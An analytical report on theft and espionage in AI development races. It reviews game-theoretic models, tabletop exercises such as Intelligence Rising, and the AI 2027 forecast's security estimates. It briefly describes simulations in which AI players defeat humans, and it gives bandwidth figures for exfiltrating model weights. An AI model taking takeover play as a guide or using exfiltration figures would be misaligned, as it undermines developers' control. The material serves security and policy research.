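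Wang's target follows a fixed rule and does not consider whether a run of failures looks staged. In the model of Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), the target instead responds to the spy's behaviour, growing less suspicious and more willing to tell the truth when the spy does nothing. This makes the spy's information more valuable and bold action more tempting. For a lagging AI developer, a bold action might be releasing a copy of a rival's unpublished technique within weeks. A developer that used the technique only inside its own systems could go unnoticed for much longer.

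### What changes when the players are AI developers

Barrachina Monfort's surprising result depends on the target knowing how accurate the spying is. A frontier developer doesn't know this, because even if it knows roughly what a leading intelligence agency can do, it doesn't know whether the agency has recruited someone on its training team. The version of the model in which only the spy knows the accuracy fits better, and in that version accurate spying helps the spy.

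Most of these models also have only one possible spy. Chen and colleagues point out that the target could remove the threat by buying its rival, if it knew which rival was spying and competition law allowed the purchase. A leading AI developer has several competitors, some backed by governments, and can't buy them all. Having more than one rival also weakens the case for letting spies look, because a show of strength that discourages one rival may spur on another.

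In the market models, the entrant loses nothing by staying out, but an AI developer or state with high enmity may refuse to quit even when it has proof that the leader is ahead. Haste by either firm also endangers no one else in the market models, whereas in the race models it does. The incumbent's gain from being spied on is a gain in profit and does not measure safety.

No published model of an AI race from 2025 or 2026 appears to let the competitors decide whether to spy, though several come close. *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (Sen, Wu and Ziani, 2026) is perhaps the nearest. It models a market in which a competitor chooses how many of an incumbent's answers to buy and train on. If the incumbent's price is low, raising it a little makes the competitor distil more, because it can't win on price and has to improve its quality. If the chance of detection rises with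 the amount of distillation, a large enough fine stops the practice completely, but it also protects the incumbent's monopoly at users' expense. When detection is unreliable, the incumbent can release a smaller, cheaper model of its own and undercut the copy. The paper can't be used to judge whether distillation discourages research, because it treats the quality of the incumbent's original model as fixed. It also doesn't include a disaster.

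The other recent models of races don't let players choose whether to spy. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm can't pay to shorten the delay before it sees a rival's hidden progress. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), knowledge spreads from the leader to the follower at an assumed rate. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, lets the United States and China choose sabotage but not spying, and finds that in a single round both choose sabotage even though cooperation would bring more growth.

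### A race in which both teams can spy

The 2013 race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman gives a rough idea of what a decision to spy might add. Take two teams with a maximum capability of 2 and an enmity of 1, so that each values its own safe success at 1 and everything else at 0. Before learning its own capability, each team secretly decides whether to place a perfect spy in the other. The spy reports the rival's capability but steals nothing. The average payoffs, before the cost of spying, are:

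| | Team B doesn't spy | Team B spies |
|---|---|---|
| **Team A doesn't spy** | 0.33, 0.33 | 0.17, 0.50 |
| **Team A spies** | 0.50, 0.17 | 0.29, 0.29 |

If only one team spies, it gains exactly as much as the other loses. If both spy, the race becomes one with public information, and each team does worse than if neither had spied.

The choice to spy is a prisoner's dilemma. Spying is worth 1/6 to a team whose rival doesn't spy and 1/8 to one whose rival does. If it costs less than 1/8, both teams spy in equilibrium, and the risk of disaster rises from 33% to 42%. If better security raises the cost above 1/6, there is an equilibrium in which neither team spies and the risk stays at 33%.

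The effect on safety reverses in the less hostile race (enmity 0.5, maximum capability 1), where public information is safer than private. Security that stopped both teams from spying would make that race more dangerous.

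## Models in which theft shortens the leader's lead

Security that protects a lead from theft can also slow the leader down. A short calculation with illustrative numbers shows when the protection is worth the delay.

### What a lead is worth when a rival may steal it

Suppose a leader is *L* months ahead, and a rival has a probability *p* of stealing something that removes a fraction *f* of that lead. The expected lead is:

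*L*(1 − *pf*)

Better security lowers the probability of theft to *q* but delays the leader's own work by *d* months. The expected lead becomes:

(*L* − *d*)(1 − *qf*)

If a theft removes 80% of the lead, and security costs one month and cuts the probability of theft from 50% to 10%, the results are:

| Lead at the start | Expected lead without the extra security | Expected lead with it |
|---|---|---|
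| 9 months | 5.4 months | 7.4 months |
| 2 months | 1.2 months | 0.9 months |

A leader with nine months gives up a small part of its lead to protect the rest. A leader with two months gives up half. Security neither helps nor hurts when:

*L* = *d*(1 − *qf*)/((*p* − *q*)*f*)

With these numbers, the break-even lead is 0.92/0.32, or about 2.9 months.

The answer depends heavily on *f*. Holloway's dates imply that Soviet atomic spying removed at least a third of the American lead. If a theft removed only a third, the break-even lead would rise to about 7.3 months, slightly longer than Epoch AI's seven-month estimate of the average American lead over China.

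The expected lead can also be a poor measure of safety. Without the extra security, the nine-month leader has a 50% chance of keeping its whole lead and a 50% chance of keeping only 1.8 months. With it, the leader has a 90% chance of keeping eight months. If the leader needs six months to test its system properly, security raises its chance of having enough time from 50% to 90%. But for a leader that starts 6.5 months ahead, security immediately cuts the lead to 5.5 months, so the chance of having enough time falls from 50% to zero, even though the expected lead rises from 3.9 months to about 5.1.

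Nobody has good estimates of *p* or *f*. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) notes that operations less ambitious than stealing weights could still erase a substantial part of a developer's lead, and that nobody yet knows whether AI will help attackers or defenders more in cybersecurity.

### When catching up makes a laggard more careful

A shorter lead can sometimes make a race safer, although the calculation treats a longer one as better. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models when this happens. Two states compete to be the first to use a powerful technology successfully. Each has a knowledge level from 1 to 3 and a fixed chance of moving up a level in every period. Both states see each other's level, then decide whether to use the technology now or wait.

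A state that goes ahead can use the most powerful version it knows how to build, or a weaker version that it understands better. Each attempt can win the race, cause a disaster for both states or achieve nothing. If one state's version is stronger, that state tries first. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and wins without risk. Winning is worth 0, a disaster is worth −1, and losing is worth −*e*, where *e* is enmity.

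The model does not include theft, but a theft that gave a level-1 laggard everything a level-2 leader knew would have the same effect as a lucky advance in research, so the model can be used to compare the risk before and after. Most of the values below are the ones Stafford, Trager and Dafoe use for this comparison, including a 1% chance of moving up a level in each period.

| Version used | Wins | Causes a disaster | Achieves nothing |
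|---|---|---|---|
| Laggard's only version | 3% | 11% | 86% |
| Weaker version, at level 2 | 13% | 1% | 86% |
| Strongest version, at level 2 | 14% | 11% | 75% |

Consider two states that are both at level 2. If they wait, each wins half the time, so each expects a payoff of −*e*/2. Trying the weaker version has a 14% chance of ending the race, which would spare the state that expected loss, and a 1% chance of disaster. It is worth trying if 0.14 × *e*/2 is more than 0.01, which means an enmity above about 0.14. Solving the whole model for several levels of enmity gives these overall risks of disaster:

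| Enmity | Laggard one level behind | Laggard has caught up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 3.4% | 6.8% |
| 0.50 | 6.7% | 6.8% |
| 0.90 | 41% | 6.8% |

At an enmity of 0.15, the leader can wait while it is ahead. Once the laggard catches up, both states start using the weaker version, and the risk doubles. At an enmity of 0.5, the leader uses the weaker version whether or not the laggard has caught up, while the laggard waits, so catching up changes almost nothing.

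At an enmity of 0.9, the laggard considers defeat nearly as bad as a disaster, so it uses its only version even though an attempt is almost four times as likely to cause a disaster as to win. A theft that brought it level with the leader would give it a safer version to use and cut the risk of disaster to a sixth. In this example, the laggard becomes willing to use the dangerous version at an enmity of about 0.8.

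A laggard whose technology is too weak for a gamble to succeed will wait, even when enmity is high. A partial theft could therefore be worse than no theft or a complete one, because it could turn a laggard with no hope of winning into one that is still behind but willing to gamble. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe similarly suspect that if great powers couldn't keep secrets, more competitors would add to the danger, because no state could then be confident of winning by waiting.

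The reassuring result at high enmity depends on the thief gaining both a more powerful technology and a better understanding of it, as happens when a state moves up a level in the model. Someone who steals an AI system's weights gets the power at once, but perhaps not the developer's knowledge of how the system fails. The model doesn't cover this case, but it assumes that risk grows as a technology's power approaches the limit of its user's understanding, so such a thief would presumably run a risk above 11% per attempt.

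Even stolen safety research can increase the danger. In another of the draft's examples, where enmity is 0.3, no state uses its most powerful version if the risk of disaster per attempt is above about 20%, but every state uses it at every stage if the risk is below about 17%. A technique that cut the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore make each attempt safer but the race as a whole more dangerous.

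### Sharing on purpose

A leader can also narrow the gap by choice. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a bargain in which a leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard stops its own research. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they aren't building weapons.

In the model, each discovery brings a steady benefit, which is larger for a state that has the discovery to itself. Any discovery might also be "transformative AI", which ends the race, rewards the winner and harms the loser. Research costs money and sometimes causes accidents that hurt both states. Under the bargain, the leader passes on one older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap stays constant. If either state breaks the bargain, both return to racing permanently.

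The leader gains a guaranteed victory and fewer accidents, and the laggard gains technology without paying for research. Whether both will keep the deal depends on the gap. In one numerical example, losing the race is costly and ordinary discoveries are quite valuable:

- **One discovery behind:** the laggard thinks it has a good chance of overtaking, so it races.
- **Two behind:** both keep the deal.
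- **Three or more behind:** the leader isn't worried enough about the laggard to share anything.

Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. A theft could therefore help or hurt cooperation. In the example, stealing one discovery would make a deal possible if the laggard started three discoveries behind, but would destroy an existing deal if it started two behind. When ordinary discoveries are worth less, any large enough gap prevents a race, because a distant laggard either accepts the deal or gives up without one.

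Paying the laggard not to compete may fail where sharing works. With payments, the gap keeps growing until the laggard is no longer a threat and the leader can stop paying. A laggard that expects this will start racing before it happens. Sharing keeps the laggard close enough to punish a leader that breaks its promise.

Stafford and Trager found that a bargain is still possible, though under fewer conditions, in a version of the model where the laggard can do research in secret and in another where the leader can hide its discoveries. They add that a laggard's ability to cheat slightly might even help, by making it more willing to join. But a steady supply of stolen technology would give the laggard less reason to make concessions in exchange for technology it could get anyway, an effect the model leaves out.

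Their historical case is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and other benefits. The United States and the Soviet Union added the sharing provisions only after other states objected to their draft. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than many people once predicted. But some studies have found that states receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons, so the treaty is encouraging but not conclusive evidence for the model.

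### A steady leak from leader to follower

Most of what a laggard learns from a leader arrives gradually, through publications, new employees and leaks as well as theft. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan represents all of this as diffusion. The follower's speed is:

*a* + *δG*

Here *a* is the speed of its own research, *G* is its gap in capability and *δ* is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. Diffusion is therefore fast when the follower is far behind and fades as it catches up. If the leader stops, the follower draws level after:

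ln(1 + *u*)/*δ* months, where *u* = *δG*/*a*

Gan assumes that the follower is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. With *a* held constant, those figures imply that *u* is about 3.9 and *δ* is about 13% a month, so diffusion accounts for 80% of the follower's progress before the leader stops. In Gan's full model, where research speeds up as AI improves, *δ* is 10.6% a month and diffusion accounts for 81%.

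A single theft would be a sudden fall in *G*. In the version with constant *a*, a theft that removed half the gap would cut the catch-up time from 12 months to 8.2, and one that removed 80% would cut it to 4.4. The second figure is higher than the 2.4 months that a proportional cut would give, because the follower must still close the last part of the gap mostly through its own slow research. If the larger theft also included techniques that doubled the speed of that research, the catch-up time would fall to 2.5 months. Stolen techniques can therefore shorten the lead by more than the immediate jump in capability suggests.

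Protecting algorithms means lowering diffusion (*δ*). Gan finds that halving it would lengthen the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, a rough stand-in for chip controls, would lengthen it only to 13.3. In Gan's scenario, if the leader paused for as long as it could while staying ahead, the chance of global catastrophe would be 29%, and halving diffusion would lower this to 18%. The comparison excludes the cost of either measure, and the scenario assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe from the leader's own development if it does not pause.

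The paper's main subject is an agreement in which both countries pause. If the follower secretly resumes work, the leader must find out and respond before the follower overtakes it. The pause freezes the gap in capability, but computing power keeps growing, so a secret project could move faster the later it began. The time needed to catch up falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two. An inspection system that took ten months to detect cheating would be fast enough at first but too slow a year later.

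The countries need more inspection to deter cheating as the time the follower needs to catch up shrinks. In Gan's main example, after about 19 months the cost of inspection exceeds what the countries gain from cooperating. A follower with as much computing power as the leader, no diffusion and the same six-month lag would catch up in 4.4 months and require about 2.7 times as much monitoring at the start. For a given lag, it is thus easier to make an agreement with a follower that depends on the leader's ideas than with one that can progress alone.

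### Where theft would enter the evolutionary models

A widely used family of race models has neither theft nor diffusion. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) introduced the original model. Developers need *W* steps to reach a large prize *B*, and in each round they either follow safety precautions or ignore them. Safe developers incur a cost and move at speed 1, while unsafe ones incur no cost and move at speed *s*. A developer that is always unsafe has a probability *r* of a setback that wipes out its gains. The model also includes smaller rewards in each round and a chance that unsafe work is exposed. Developers tend to copy the strategy with the highest payoff.

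When the prize is close and large, everyone is better off if all play safe, as long as *r* is above 1 − 1/*s*. But imitation favours safe play only if *r* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*). For *s* = 1.5, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. When *r* is between the two thresholds, developers drift into unsafe play that leaves them all worse off.

*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) models the same race on networks where some developers have many more competitors than others, and finds less unsafe behaviour. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends a later version of the game to more than two companies. Neither paper includes theft. A review, *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), notes that models of AI development have mostly covered arms races and winner-takes-all contests.

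Theft would most naturally enter where the model awards the prize. Suppose that, with probability *k*, the slower developer copies the faster one's work just before the finish. The two then share the prize, and the copy carries the same risk of a setback. Leaving out the smaller rewards, the average payoffs per round, in units of *B*/*W*, are:

| | Against a safe developer | Against an unsafe developer |
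|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 1/2 | (1 − *r*)*sk*/2 |
| **Unsafe** | (1 − *r*)*s*(1 − *k*/2) | (1 − *r*)*s*/2 |

Imitation favours safe play when the payoffs in the top row add up to more than those in the bottom row, which happens when:

*r* > 1 − 1/(*s*(3 − 2*k*))

With *s* = 1.5, the threshold falls from 78% without theft to 67% when *k* is 0.5 and to 33% when theft is certain. Theft makes safe play more attractive here because it reduces the value of coming first.

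This result offers limited reassurance because the model excludes the case that worries people most, in which a reckless laggard steals from a careful leader. The developers start level and only their safety choices affect their speed, so the one with something to steal is always the unsafe one. The number of steps is also fixed, so the fear of theft can't discourage research, whereas it does in the model by Chen and colleagues.

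*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 participants who raced in pairs for money in a version of this game. A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice 1.5 steps. The maximum risk of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Players were more likely to choose the unsafe option when they were behind. After a round in which both players chose the safe option, each extra step ahead lowered a player's odds of choosing the unsafe one by about a quarter. An opponent's unsafe choice in the previous round raised those odds by more than 80%. If developers behaved like this, a theft that narrowed the gap would make the laggard more careful and the leader less careful. If the leader then made an unsafe choice, the laggard might respond with one too.

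The evidence for the effect of position is fairly weak. Fernández Domingos and Han had planned to test whether the level of risk and the players' attitudes to risk affected their choices, and found no support for either effect. They looked at position afterwards, and its effect was statistically significant in one version of the analysis but not in another. For players who had just made an unsafe choice, the estimated effects were in the opposite direction. An unsafe choice also endangered only the player who made it, so the experiment can't show how people behave when a mistake would harm everyone.

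### Why a developer may spend too little on security

A developer pays the whole cost of its security but suffers only part of the harm from a theft. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) point out in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that a stolen model threatens society as well as its developer's business if the thief uses it maliciously. *Safety Not Guaranteed* cites as an example a theft from before the AI race, when criminals stole cyberweapons from the US government and put people around the world at risk by using them.

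Suppose better security costs $200 million and lowers the chance of theft from 50% to 10%. If a theft would cost the developer $300 million, the security saves it $120 million on average, so a developer that considers only its own losses won't buy it. If the theft would also cost other people $700 million, the expected saving for everyone is $400 million, twice the price.

Much of the harm that theft does to people other than the developer comes from lost time. Pilz and colleagues argue that dangerous capabilities spread even without theft, because training a model to a given standard keeps getting cheaper. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Society can use the delay before a capability spreads to prepare, for example by having the best models find and fix software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Theft shortens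 that delay for everyone, but the developer cannot charge everyone for preserving it.

A close race makes the problem worse, because the damage a thief can do depends on how capable the stolen model is, while the developer's loss depends largely on the size of its lead. A developer two months ahead may have a model as dangerous as that of a developer nine months ahead, but in the illustration at the start, protecting the model would shorten the first developer's expected lead.

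Each developer's security also does less good if other developers remain vulnerable to theft. If three developers have equally capable models and each has an independent 10% chance of losing its model, the chance that a thief gets at least one is 27%. If one developer's risk is 50% instead, the chance rises to 60%. This reasoning fits Anthropic's position that it can't commit to the security it recommends for the whole industry unless other developers do too, although costs and technical obstacles also help to explain that position.

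Developers will not necessarily underinvest in security. A developer that expected to lose as much revenue as the companies in Kao and Tadepalli's study would have good reason to protect itself. A company can even spend more on security than is best for society, because some of the profit it protects would otherwise have gone to rivals or to customers through lower prices. This argument is much stronger when the company is protecting a way to train models cheaply than when it is protecting a model that could help someone build a weapon.

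### Which of these numbers anyone has measured

| Quantity | Best available evidence | How solid it is |
|---|---|---|
| Lead of American over Chinese models | Epoch AI's average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 | An estimate that leaves out models kept secret |
| Probability of theft | Court cases and experts' ratings of attacks | A guess |
| Share of the lead that a theft removes | Holloway's dates for the atomic bomb | A guess for AI |
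| Delay caused by strong security | Experts' descriptions of the burden on researchers | A guess |
| Rate of diffusion | Gan's calculation from a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time | A guess, since both inputs are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group |
| Enmity and the risk of disaster | None | Chosen by the modellers |
| Speed gained by ignoring safety | None; the experiment used 1.5 | Chosen by the modellers |
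| Effect of falling behind on caution | The experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han | Measured, but not in developers |

A developer could fill some of these gaps fairly easily. It could measure the delay by giving two teams similar projects and having one work under strict security. It could estimate what a theft is worth by giving a third team last year's methods and a folder of newer documents, and timing how long it takes to reach the company's present results. Both experiments would be expensive, and the developer might not want to publish the results, since thieves could learn from the second which documents to look for.

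## Tabletop games of the AI race

Anyone who puts theft into a mathematical model of a race has to assume how often it happens. In a tabletop game, people play governments and AI companies for a few hours and decide whether to steal, and a facilitator tells them what happened. Researchers at the universities of Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State developed Intelligence Rising, the best-documented game of this kind. Its players steal often, but the facilitator largely decides how well stealing works, so the games are better evidence of what people might try than of what they would achieve.

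### How a theft works in Intelligence Rising

*Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) describes early sessions of the game in which players chose their own roles and could attempt anything, including espionage to get a rival's intellectual property. The designers then added a fixed system for AI research and eight roles: the president and defence chief of both the United States and China, and the chief executive and head of AI at both Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Tencent. A typical game now has four teams, which may include OpenAI or DeepSeek, and takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025).

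In each turn, the teams negotiate, then commit to their moves without knowing what the others have chosen. A team divides its AI "talent" among research projects and rolls one die per unit of talent to see whether each project succeeds. It also chooses two policy actions, which can be anything from a treaty to a cyberattack. The facilitator decides their outcomes based on the team's budget and its scores for cyber power, military power and influence.

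Each technology unlocks more advanced ones. The most advanced is radically transformative AI, which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

Under these rules, a theft would go roughly like this:

1. A lagging team uses one of its two policy actions to steal a rival's model, and keeps the action secret.
2. The facilitator considers the team's cyber power, perhaps rolls a die, and tells the thief the result in private.
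3. If the theft succeeds, the facilitator decides which technology it unlocks and whether the victim notices.
4. A victim that notices can respond in the next turn, for example by retaliating or by demanding a treaty.

Theft uses a policy action but no talent, so a team can steal without doing any less research. In reality, theft may have a greater downside. East German industries that received more stolen information filed fewer patents, and nothing in these rules would produce a similar effect.

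The chance of success that the facilitator assigns to a theft can decide the race. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a research project succeeds if at least one die shows a six. A leader with six dice then advances in 67% of turns, and a laggard with two dice in 31%. If the laggard also attempts a theft each turn with a 50% chance of success, its chance of advancing while it is behind rises to 65%, almost the same as the leader's. If the facilitator thinks theft is hard and sets the chance at 10%, the laggard advances in only 38% of turns and soon falls further behind.

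### What the facilitators remembered

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets was among the most common events, and cyber operations were widespread. Teams often reached radically transformative AI at about the same time.

Frequent theft could explain the last finding, since a trailing team that keeps stealing stays close to the leader. But the study wasn't designed to measure how much theft contributed, and the length of a turn could produce the same pattern. In early versions of the game, a turn represented one or two years. Epoch AI puts the average American lead over China at seven months, and two teams that far apart could easily finish in the same turn without any theft. Turns that long also can't represent a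 theft that cuts a lead from nine months to two.

The findings come from three senior facilitators who had all helped design the game. Each wrote down the lessons he had drawn, and the three then sorted their answers into groups in a session led by a colleague who had not facilitated any of the games. To help them remember, they had forms on which facilitators were supposed to record, after each game, how prominent each of 11 themes had been, including espionage and cyber operations.

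Facilitators had completed the forms for only 17 of the 43 games, so "among the most common" is a shared impression rather than a count. A count from the forms would also be imprecise. If theft had featured in 12 of the 17 games, for example, its true frequency could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 90%, assuming the 17 were a random sample. The three facilitators had also been comparing notes for years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent opinions would be. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge this problem and the risk that facilitators push the story in particular directions.

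The players knew more about AI than most people do. In at least 10 games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance, and in 15 others more than half were training to do so. Four games were for AI companies. The players probably had a realistic idea of what is worth stealing. They may also have expected a dangerous race, because the facilitators found most groups by word of mouth among people interested in AI risk.

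In the games, governments that thought they were losing sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying its most advanced AI, Axios reported. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which argues against a US race to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), cites the study of these games. It argues that rivals may keep pace with an American project by stealing from it, but that the project may provoke them to attack if they can't.

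The games offer only weak support for this dilemma. They suggest that players consider both theft and attack, but not that they attack more often when theft is hard. To test that, the facilitators could set the chance of a successful theft at 10% in half of their games and 50% in the other half, then compare how often the laggards attacked.

### From a secret build-up to an attack

In one online game, which its players later described in detail, fear of one team's cyber power helped destroy an agreement among all the teams, even though nobody stole a model.

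The person playing China had played before, and spent the first turns secretly building cyber power. China also asked the United States and Alphabet to share their intellectual property in return for its good behaviour. Meanwhile, the US team was negotiating an agreement to stop most work on more capable AI. In one draft, China promised not to hack and to give up a point of cyber power. China's player left that promise out of the next draft, and the US team, rushing to finish the turn, signed it without noticing.

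When the US team realised how far ahead China was in cyber power, it agreed to ignore it if Alphabet broke the agreement by researching cyber weapons. Alphabet instead began working openly on artificial general intelligence, which in this game means a highly capable AI that pursues its own goals. China responded by attacking Alphabet's headquarters with conventional forces and its servers with cyber power. The attack left Alphabet with one unit of talent, so it could roll only one die, and the roll failed. The United States retaliated with nuclear weapons, but China's coalition still won the race. A roll of a ten-sided die determined that China's own advanced AI was safe.

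A formal race model, in which players typically choose only how fast or how carefully to work, would leave out much of this. Such a model does not represent a clause that disappears from a treaty, or a government that lets a company cheat because it fears a rival's hackers.

Some of the drama, however, came from the game's rules and its facilitator. Alphabet's player had wanted to do the research in secret but didn't understand how secret actions worked. China's player had considered only anonymous cyberattacks until the facilitator mentioned in private that other countries would condone military force. With a different facilitator, the same players might have kept their conflict to espionage.

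The rules also encouraged extreme moves, because either one team could win or everyone could lose. A player who cared only about winning had no reason to prefer a rival's safe success to a disaster, which corresponds to an enmity of 1 in a race model. A US player felt this pressure and later wished for a version that all the teams could win together.

### Other exercises since 2025

RAND has run a series of exercises in which participants advise the US president on an AI crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of one scenario, which begins with American intelligence reports that China has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading US company says it has already reached AGI and asks the government for support.

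The scenario gives participants intelligence obtained by espionage, so they don't have to spy or steal. They debated whether the technical claims were true, and wanted the government to be better able to judge such claims itself. In the race models where competitors know each other's capabilities, by contrast, everyone believes the information. Participants more worried about falling behind China wanted to speed up American work or hinder China's, while those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. The same intelligence could therefore speed up the race or slow it down, depending on who advises the president.

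The AI Futures Project runs a game in which one person plays the AI. Adler describes taking that role in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. Each 30-minute round covers a few months, so a seven-month lead can matter more than it does in Intelligence Rising. But Adler points out that his plans were probably worse than a superintelligence's would be. Theft late in such a race is hard to simulate for the same reason, because nobody at the table knows how well a far more capable AI could break into a rival's computers or defend its own.

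In another run of the exercise, a competent US government that was very worried about AI arranged an international pause, and the humans won easily. The AIs won easily in a further run where the Chinese government was the competent and worried one. One player attributed the difference mainly to China's weaker bargaining position, since the United States had more computing power and more influence abroad. Two games can't establish that explanation, but they suggest that assumptions about governments can matter as much as the players' actions.

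In some games, the theft has already happened when play begins. Contrary Research, part of a venture capital firm, offers a game based on the AI 2027 scenario, a written forecast. In the game's background story, China steals a model's weights in a two-hour cyberattack in early 2027, and the United States authorises retaliation. The players' later choices might be informative, but the game can't provide evidence that such a theft is likely, because its designers wrote the theft into the story.

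A problem with most of these games is that Americans or Europeans usually have to guess what China would do. Of the 43 games of Intelligence Rising, 28 took place in Britain or the United States and none in China, though eight were online. In the game that ended in an attack, the person playing China thought afterwards that China's moves had been too calculating for real Chinese politicians. A US player was unsure whether to imitate a real administration or play an altruist who had got into government.

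The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, tried another solution in a July 2026 exercise with members of Congress on cyberattacks. According to CSIS's *Red Kraken*, an AI agent trained on documented Chinese cyber operations played Beijing. Such an agent may well imitate known behaviour better than an American guest could, but it has less training data on China's most careful spies, whose operations are rarely documented.

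### Why players' choices may be realistic, and where they aren't

There is some evidence that role-play helps people predict decisions. Avin and colleagues cite research in which people acting out the two sides of a real conflict came much closer to the actual parties' decisions than people who only imagined themselves in the other side's position. Even experts did badly when they relied on imagination alone. This is a good reason to take players' reactions to a theft seriously, though the research concerned decisions in conflicts, not the chance that a hacker gets through a company's defences.

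Avin and colleagues found that players in the early games sometimes forgave espionage and sabotage once a common threat appeared, such as an unsafe technology close to completion. Stafford and Trager's model of a sharing bargain rules this out, because a single breach ends cooperation for good. If real governments are as forgiving as the players, cooperation could survive the discovery of a spy. However, forgiveness is easier in a game, where nobody has really lost anything.

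Players also risk nothing outside the game by stealing. A real thief risks prison, as Linwei Ding did, and a company caught stealing can lose its customers' trust, but for a player, getting caught makes the next turn more interesting. The games therefore probably exaggerate how readily employees and companies would steal. They should exaggerate less for states, since an intelligence officer working from their own country has little reason to fear a foreign court.

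## Written forecasts of theft and their record so far

Unlike the thefts in a tabletop game, those in a written forecast are meant as predictions, with dates and numbers that readers can check later. The most detailed forecast of theft from an AI developer appears in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month story of an AI race that drew on about 25 tabletop exercises. Its main theft is set in February 2027, so only the events leading up to it can be checked so far.

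### One theft, in February 2027

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that leads the AI race, and DeepCent, a Chinese competitor about six months behind. In mid-2026 the Chinese government begins merging its companies' AI research, and its intelligence agencies plan to steal OpenBrain's weights. The agencies already routinely collect the company's algorithmic insights, but they think they may be able to steal the weights only once, because OpenBrain will notice and improve its security. They must choose whether to steal the current model, Agent-1, or wait for a better one.

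China waits, then steals the unreleased Agent-2. An AI system that monitors OpenBrain's network detects the transfer, the company tells the White House, and military and intelligence staff join its security team. The United States retaliates with cyberattacks, which do little damage because China has cut its main data centre off from outside networks. One spy keeps sending insights to Beijing until August, when the US government wiretaps OpenBrain's employees and catches the spy. Russia also tries to steal Agent-2 but fails. It obtains insights but has no large AI project to use them in.

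By the scenario's numbers, waiting to steal Agent-2 is a reasonable gamble. Stealing Agent-1 in early 2026 would have sped up China's research by nearly 50%. Agent-2 triples research speed, but China's own models would by then have sped up its research about 1.5 times, so stealing Agent-2 roughly doubles China's pace. A thief with only one chance should therefore wait if it thinks it has more than a 50% chance of stealing Agent-2 later. This ignores the months of faster research lost by waiting.

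### The numbers behind the story

*Security Forecast* (2025), published separately by Dean, one of the scenario's writers, gives the estimates behind the theft. It rates the security of weights and of insights on RAND's scale of security levels, and adds a numerical test for each. For weights, a level means a 95% chance of holding off the attacker class of the same number for two months. For insights, it means a 95% chance of losing no more than one of the ten most important kilobytes of information from the past month.

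| OpenBrain | Dec 2025 | Dec 2026 | Apr 2027 | Aug 2027 | Dec 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the weights (terabytes) | 4 | 8 | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| Transfer rate a thief needs (terabytes a month) | 1 | 2.5 | 5 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Security level for weights | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 4.3 | 5 |
| Security level for insights | 2.0 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 5 |
| Staff with access to important insights | 1,500 | 2,000 | 300 | 200 | 100 |
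| Staff leaking to China | 10 | 20 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain's security level for model weights is between 3.3 and 3.8 in February 2027. The company can stop criminals but can't reliably stop an ordinary operation by a leading intelligence agency, and China has people inside the company to help. After the theft, government support raises the level above 4. AI also takes over much of the research, so OpenBrain can cut the number of people with access from 2,000 to 200, and most of the spies lose their access.

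Some of the transfer rates don't match the file sizes. A thief with two months needs to move half the file each month, which fits the 2027 figures. But the rate for December 2026 should be 4 terabytes a month, not 2.5, and the rate for December 2025 should be 2, not 1. These errors make theft look easier than Dean's definition implies.

Copying 4 terabytes a month takes only about 1.5 megabytes a second, a speed many home internet connections reach. If a developer limited outgoing data to one megabyte a second, copying 8 terabytes would take 93 days, too long for a thief with two months. However, the scenario itself describes the stolen file as about 3 terabytes, which would take only 35 days, so whether the limit passes Dean's test depends on which file size is used.

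Dean also writes that stealing insights takes about a million times less bandwidth than stealing weights, comparing 1 kilobyte with 2 terabytes. The correct ratio is two billion, so limiting outgoing data protects insights even less than Dean's figure suggests.

The estimate of the number of spies assumes that 0.5% of the staff with access are leaking, rising to 1% in 2026. Dean bases the 0.5% on the thousand most important people in the Manhattan Project, which implies about five spies among them. Known spies made up a far smaller share of the project's whole workforce.

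### What the polls asked

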